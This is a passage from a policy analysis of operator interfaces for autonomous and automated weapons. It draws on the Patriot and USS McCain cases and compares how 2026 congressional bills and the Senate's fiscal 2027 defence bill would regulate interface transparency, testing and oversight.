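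The Mode IV case complicates the argument for measurable requirements. A pass mark would have helped with the McCain's console, because someone would have had to run a trial. But the military already had evidence that Mode IV was failing. It needed an official with the duty and the money to fix the fault, or one who could restrict the weapon's use until it was fixed.

The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control of Patriot's major actions through changes to the software, displays and training. But the benefit depends on fixing the other two shortfalls. If the identification system fails and the link to headquarters is weak, an operator who has to confirm a "ballistic missile" has little evidence except the label, so the extra step would slow the weapon down without making the decision much better. The example console has the same weakness if its only evidence of a radar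 vehicle is the classifier's output.

Later tests also had to simulate crowded airspace. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, reported for fiscal year 2005 that Patriot had shown it could intercept several ballistic missiles at once. To evaluate a whole battalion, however, testers needed simulators that could present the system with realistic numbers of targets, including friendly aircraft. In a test with missiles alone, the automatic operation that proved dangerous in Iraq would have scored well.

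Part of the remedy depended on the Army's plan to turn Patriot gradually into a new system, MEADS, by about 2015. MEADS was to have all-round radar coverage and better links to other air defences, which the board thought would improve operators' picture of the sky. But the board expected a difficult transition and advised the Army to keep upgrading Patriot in the meantime. That was good advice, since the United States never fielded MEADS, and it shows the risk of postponing an interface fix to the next program.

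Patriot also exposes a weakness in the exemptions from senior review. A new weapon that did the same job and let its operator intervene would probably be exempt under the 2023 edition of Directive 3000.09, because it would defend installations against time-critical or saturation attacks. The exemption is based on the attack the weapon is meant to stop, but Patriot crews spent most of the war waiting for such attacks while many friendly aircraft flew nearby. A reviewer would need to ask how the crews coped with that.

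### Evidence that human factors work helps

Accidents are a poor way to measure the value of human factors work. Investigators study consoles involved in disasters, but rarely study poorly designed ones that have not been in a disaster or well-designed ones that prevented a mistake. A fairer test would compare similar equipment developed with and without human factors work.

The Navy's 2017 review contains one partial comparison, between surface ships and submarines. Over two years, inspectors found an average of 35 faults in the navigation equipment of 40 cruisers, destroyers and minesweepers, and six in that of 24 submarines, although the basic equipment was the same. Faults serious enough to prevent certification averaged six on the surface ships and two on the submarines. Navy experts attributed the difference to submarine technicians, who both operate and maintain their equipment and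 tend to be more proficient.

The manpower, personnel and training domains of HSI cover who does which job and with what skills, so the comparison suggests that these domains matter. However, submarine crews also work to higher standards in general, which could explain some of the difference, and the comparison measures the condition of equipment, not whether operators understand a display.

When a submarine receives a new tactical system, the Navy tells the crew which watchkeeping qualifications are no longer valid and how to regain them. By contrast, the training assessment for the McCain's new bridge omitted the requirements for the enlisted sailors who stood watch at the helm.

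The revised bridge system could provide much better evidence, because the old and new versions are in use on the same class of ship. So far, the public evidence is mostly that users approve of the new version. Sullivan quotes sailors who like it and find it easier to enter data accurately, but gives no error rates.

The Navy could make a proper comparison without much difficulty by having crews transfer steering and speed between stations on each version in a laboratory while observers counted the mistakes. If 10% of transfers went wrong on the old version and 2% on the new one, about 140 transfers on each would give the Navy an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. It would need somewhat more transfers if the same few sailors did them all.

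A trial would cost little compared with an accident. Apart from the deaths, the collision did more than $100 million of damage to the McCain. If a trial cost $1 million, a hypothetical but generous figure, it would pay for itself by reducing the chance of one such collision by one percentage point.

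## Would putting interface requirements into law make them stronger?

A statute would be harder for the Department of Defense to weaken than Directive 3000.09, and it could give Congress more ways to learn about a bad interface. But the main 2026 bills repeat much of the directive's general wording, and none sets a numerical standard that a console must meet.

The secretary or deputy secretary can rewrite the directive without Congress's approval, as long as the department notifies the defence committees within 30 days. The deputy secretary can also waive the senior review in an emergency. A statute has to pass both chambers and normally needs the president's signature. Only another statute can change it, and officials can waive only the parts it allows them to.

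Even under the 2026 bills, the company that builds the example console would be bound only by its contract, because the bills place their duties on the secretary and other officials. A law can also be as vague as a directive. The 2019 law on HSI, for example, requires an official to coordinate the work but does not specify a result.

### What the bills contain

Four of the 2026 bills show the range of approaches:

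- Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced S. 4707, the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), on 8 June.
- Senator Mark Kelly introduced S. 4682, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), on 4 June.
- Senator Adam Schiff introduced S. 4697, the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), or HALO Act, on 8 June.
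- Representative Don Beyer and three colleagues introduced H.R. 9729, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* (2026), on 16 July.

| | Coons-Reed | Kelly | HALO Act | Beyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Readily understandable" interface | Yes | Not in those words | Yes, and it must separate the operator's actions from the weapon's | No |
| Status information | Not named | Status and "decision logic" | Real-time or near-real-time status, including the quality of the data | Not named |
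| Means to intervene | Operators can deactivate a weapon that misbehaves | Operators can stop an attack "when appropriate given system design" | Clear procedures to terminate and disable all functions | The department identifies who is responsible for terminating force |
| Training | Available, periodically reviewed and used | Regular proficiency tests, and retraining after software updates | Reviewed every quarter | Not named |
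| Records | System data after initial operational testing | Target data, decision logic and operators' actions | The same as Kelly, plus the accountable commander | Not named |
| Who certifies before fielding | Under secretary for research and engineering, consulting the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, for weapons that can attack unsupervised | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition, with the vice chairman | Nobody |
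| Waivers | Updated legal review only | None | None | None |

#### Coons and Reed

The Coons-Reed bill improves one part of the directive's interface requirement and drops another. It would require that operators have a "clear ability" to activate and deactivate functions, whereas the directive requires only a clear procedure, which could be a page in a manual. But the bill leaves out transparent feedback on system status. A tester could still argue for feedback such as a countdown on the console, because a separate clause requires that operators can "detect and avoid unintended consequences". That argument would be easier to win if the bill mentioned feedback.

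The exemptions are a bigger problem. Under the directive, a weapon that is exempt from the senior review must still have an understandable interface. The Coons-Reed bill exempts supervised defensive weapons from its general policy, and its interface clause applies only to systems that the policy covers. A ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles would therefore have no statutory interface requirement. The bill also omits the directive's condition that exempt weapons of this kind defend a crewed platform or an occupied installation.

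A further exemption covers weapons that no operator continuously monitors. The secretary would have to review such a weapon, find it safer and more reliable than verified alternatives with continuous supervision, and notify the defence committees. The exemption would apply if no committee objected within 30 days. This sensibly handles the argument that certified software can be safer than a tired operator, since it requires a comparison and gives Congress a veto. But the bill does not specify what evidence the comparison needs.

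The bill is stricter than the directive in other ways. It has no general waiver of the review for urgent military need, and each verification would expire after three years. The test director would also have to ensure that interfaces are understandable under every acquisition pathway, including in small drone programs whose test plans the director does not currently have to approve.

#### Kelly

The Kelly bill goes further than the directive by requiring that operators get enough information about a weapon's status and "decision logic" to understand and control it. The console might have to show, for example, that the software had labelled a vehicle as a radar because it recognised a dish, even though it had detected no radar emissions. This would give the operator a reason to check the target again.

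The bill's qualifications weaken it. All its design requirements apply only "to the maximum extent practicable", and the requirement for a way to stop an attack applies only when "appropriate given system design". A company could build a munition with no radio receiver and then argue that the design made a stop control inappropriate.

The Kelly bill's most original idea is a channel for operators to report, "without fear of reprisal", that an interface is inadequate. The HALO Act protects people who report concerns about military AI in general, but only the Kelly bill specifically mentions interfaces. Such a channel might have helped before the McCain collision, when sailors worked around their touch screens and the Navy's fault database contained nothing about the screens. It would have helped less with Patriot, whose identification problem was already well known. The bill does not require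 anyone to answer an operator's report or fix the fault.

Kelly would also create a repository of incidents, modelled on aviation safety reporting, that would include near misses and failures of "human-machine interaction". If a console operator meant to stop munition 3 but stopped munition 2, and munition 3 missed, the department would have to record the event even though nobody was hurt. Over a few years, such records could show that one screen caused far more mistakes than another.

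#### The HALO Act

Schiff's bill, the HALO Act, has the best interface clause of the four. It requires the interface to show how tasks are divided between operator and weapon, which the directive gives only as an example of what an understandable interface might show. It also requires feedback on the "quality and sufficiency" of the data the weapon relies on, so if snow covered a munition's camera, the console would have to warn the operator. MIL-STD-1472's general rules for displays do not clearly require such a warning.

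The bill would also bar an armed drone that lost its communications link from attacking targets that an authorised person had not already selected. For the console, this probably means that a jammed munition must break off its attack, because the operator never selected the individual vehicle. However, the clause also mentions "general classes" of targets, so a company could argue that the operator had selected the class of radar vehicles before launch.

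Supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed platforms would lose their exemption from senior review if their engagement zone included densely populated areas or essential civilian infrastructure. For example, a counter-drone gun at an airbase beside a town would need the review.

Some of the drafting is careless. A clause on urgent defence exempts "unmanned aircraft systems" when nobody has time to authorise each engagement and no death or serious injury is foreseeable, though the drafters presumably meant to exempt defences against drones. The console's armed munitions would not qualify for this exemption, since they could foreseeably kill someone.

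#### Beyer

Beyer's bill doesn't mention interfaces, but it might change the console more than the other three bills would. For five years after enactment, a commander or operator would have to verify any target using a second source, or data that did not come exclusively from AI. The live camera picture might meet this requirement. But if the operator is busy with munition 2 when munition 5 finds a vehicle, munition 5 attacks before anyone has verified its target. The simplest way to comply would be to make each munition wait for the operator, which would make the weapon semi-autonomous.

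The bill's rule would not apply to missile defence. In other cases, it would apply in addition to Directive 3000.09 "or any successor regulation", so whether operators were entitled to a screen they could understand would still depend on the department's wording.

### The Senate committee's version

None of these bills needs to pass by itself to have an effect, because the Senate Armed Services Committee put much of the Coons-Reed and Kelly text into its draft of the annual defence authorisation act for fiscal 2027. Arms Control Today reports that the committee's Republican majority accepted the language into the base text. The draft would require systems to:

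- allow operators to supervise them
- include ways to intervene in or terminate the use of force
- include fail-safes that enable manual control
- give controllers adequate monitoring data
- keep records of target selection data and logic.

The draft would also create an incident repository and write the existing senior review into law. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026), it would essentially ban lethal force by autonomous weapons "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment".

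Giving controllers "monitoring data" could restore some of the feedback missing from the Coons-Reed bill. How much it restores depends on how "adequate" is interpreted, and that term is no easier to test than "transparent". The fail-safe for manual control cannot work once jamming has cut the link to a munition.

The draft would make the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation responsible for ensuring that these weapons work as expected in realistic conditions. But Arms Control Today also reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, even though the office would have more weapons to check. Congress could reject the cut, but only through spending legislation.

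#### Testing by a new command

The committee's draft would also let the department set up a combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems. DefenseScoop's *Senate pushes DOD to create new combatant command for unmanned systems* (2026) reports that the command would have special authority over testing and limited authority to buy equipment. PRIA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, an automated summary of the bill, adds that the commander would lead operational testing of these systems and could buy small amounts of test and prototype equipment, capped at $20 million per contract.

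The same command might therefore train the console's operators, use the munitions and run the trial that determines whether the operators can cope. A command whose own people will use the console has more reason than a purchasing office to care about a confusing screen, but it also has more reason to want the munitions quickly. The test director would provide a useful outside check, particularly by insisting that trials include several alerts at once.

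### Where the defence act stands

The draft was not law as of the latest available records, and it has moved slowly through Congress. MeriTalk reports that the House Armed Services Committee approved its version, H.R. 8800, by 44 votes to 12 on 4 June, and the Senate committee approved its own by 18 to 9 the following week. Both chambers must pass a bill, agree on a common text and vote again before the president can sign it.

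A Senate vote to move towards debate on the bill failed by 50 to 46 on 14 July, according to LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026). Such a vote normally needs 60 in favour. It is unclear whether the full House has voted on its own version, or whether the two chambers have begun to settle on a final text. Unfinished bills lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

The House committee's version instead requires the department to update its policies on AI and autonomous weapons, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*. The House version would leave the interface wording to the department, while the Senate version would put some of it into law. In the final act, negotiators could also keep the incident repository and drop the design rules, or the reverse.

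### The case for a law

The best argument for a statute is that it would outlast the officials who now control the directive. As things stand, the department could drop the interface requirement from the update that the president ordered and tell Congress afterwards. If the requirement were in a statute, the department would first have to persuade Congress to change the law.

A law would also give Congress better information. The Coons-Reed bill requires a report every year until 2037, and Kelly's requires a classified briefing on incidents twice a year. The HALO Act goes furthest, as it would require the secretary, about a year after enactment, to attest whether each covered weapon in use complied and to stop using any that did not. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* calls for robust safeguards in the fiscal 2027 act on safety,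 ethical and legal grounds.

These benefits depend on Congress using the information. A committee that received 30 reports of misread countdowns could hold a hearing or withhold money, but it could also do nothing.

### The case against

One objection is that a statute locks in its wording, but this is a limited problem because Congress can correct mistakes in the defence authorisation act it passes every year. The directive's 2012 interface wording also lasted ten years without legislation. The HALO Act would tie weapons to the department's ethical principles for AI "as in effect on January 1, 2025". If researchers found a better way to keep operators informed, the department might have to follow an outdated document as well as the new one. The Coons-Reed bill mostly avoids this by citing instructions "or successor" versions.

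Delay is a more serious concern. Suppose the department had 60 weapons that needed verification under the Coons-Reed bill. If each verification expired after three years, officials would have to repeat about 20 reviews a year. If a review took six weeks and the office could handle only two at a time, it could finish about 17 a year and would fall behind before it reviewed any new weapons. Officials would then be tempted to approve renewals from paperwork alone. They would use their time better if they repeated a full trial only when the software, the workload or the operators' training had changed.

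Beyer's bill would at least require a report on how often its rules had prevented or postponed the use of force. But the report would not have to count the wrong strikes that the rules had prevented, so readers would see the drawbacks of the extra checks without the benefit.

A law may also repeat undefined terms. The Coons-Reed bill does include a definition of "appropriate levels of human judgment", which sets two levels for weapons: Level 1 for those that pose little or no risk to people if they fail, and Level 2 for those that pose a moderate or high risk. The console would clearly be Level 2. But the bill does not specify what a person must do at Level 2, so the definition measures how dangerous the weapon is without measuring how much judgment its operator exercises.

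A subtler risk is that a weak statute would become the new maximum. If Congress passed the Coons-Reed interface clause unchanged, the department could revise the directive to match it, remove the words "transparent feedback", and argue that it had met the law's requirements. Nobody can currently cite an act of Congress to justify a less informative screen.

On balance, a law is worth having for the duties that a hurried department is most likely to drop, such as realistic operator trials on every acquisition pathway, record-keeping, and protection for people who report faults. Detailed rules about displays belong instead in a design standard that specialists can revise.

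### Does any bill supply the missing measure?

None of the four sets a success rate, a time limit or a workload for the operator. The Coons-Reed and HALO bills repeat "readily understandable to trained operators" without adding a threshold, so a military service could defend fielding a confusing console under either bill much as it can under the directive.

Under the HALO Act, testing "may" include whether operators have "enough time to exercise judgment" and can reject a recommendation. These tests are close to what is needed, but the bill makes them optional, so a program that never timed an operator would still comply.

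Kelly's bill offers the best chance of a numerical standard. Within 18 months of enactment, the test director would have to publish standards for testing AI in autonomous weapons, including benchmarks for "human-machine team performance". A benchmark could specify how many alerts should occur at once in a trial and how testers should count late responses. Publishing the benchmarks would give companies a common method, while the test scenarios stayed secret. Arms Control Today's list of the Kelly provisions in the Senate committee's draft does not include these benchmarks, so they may have been dropped.

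Congress could get most of the benefit with a short clause that suits every weapon. Before a trial, each program would have to state what share of wrong attacks trained operators must stop under the heaviest workload the service expects. After the trial, it would have to report the result to the test director and the defence committees. If the console's program had set a requirement of 95% and its operators stopped 88%, the service could still ask to field the munitions, but it would have to explain the 7-point shortfall to Congress.
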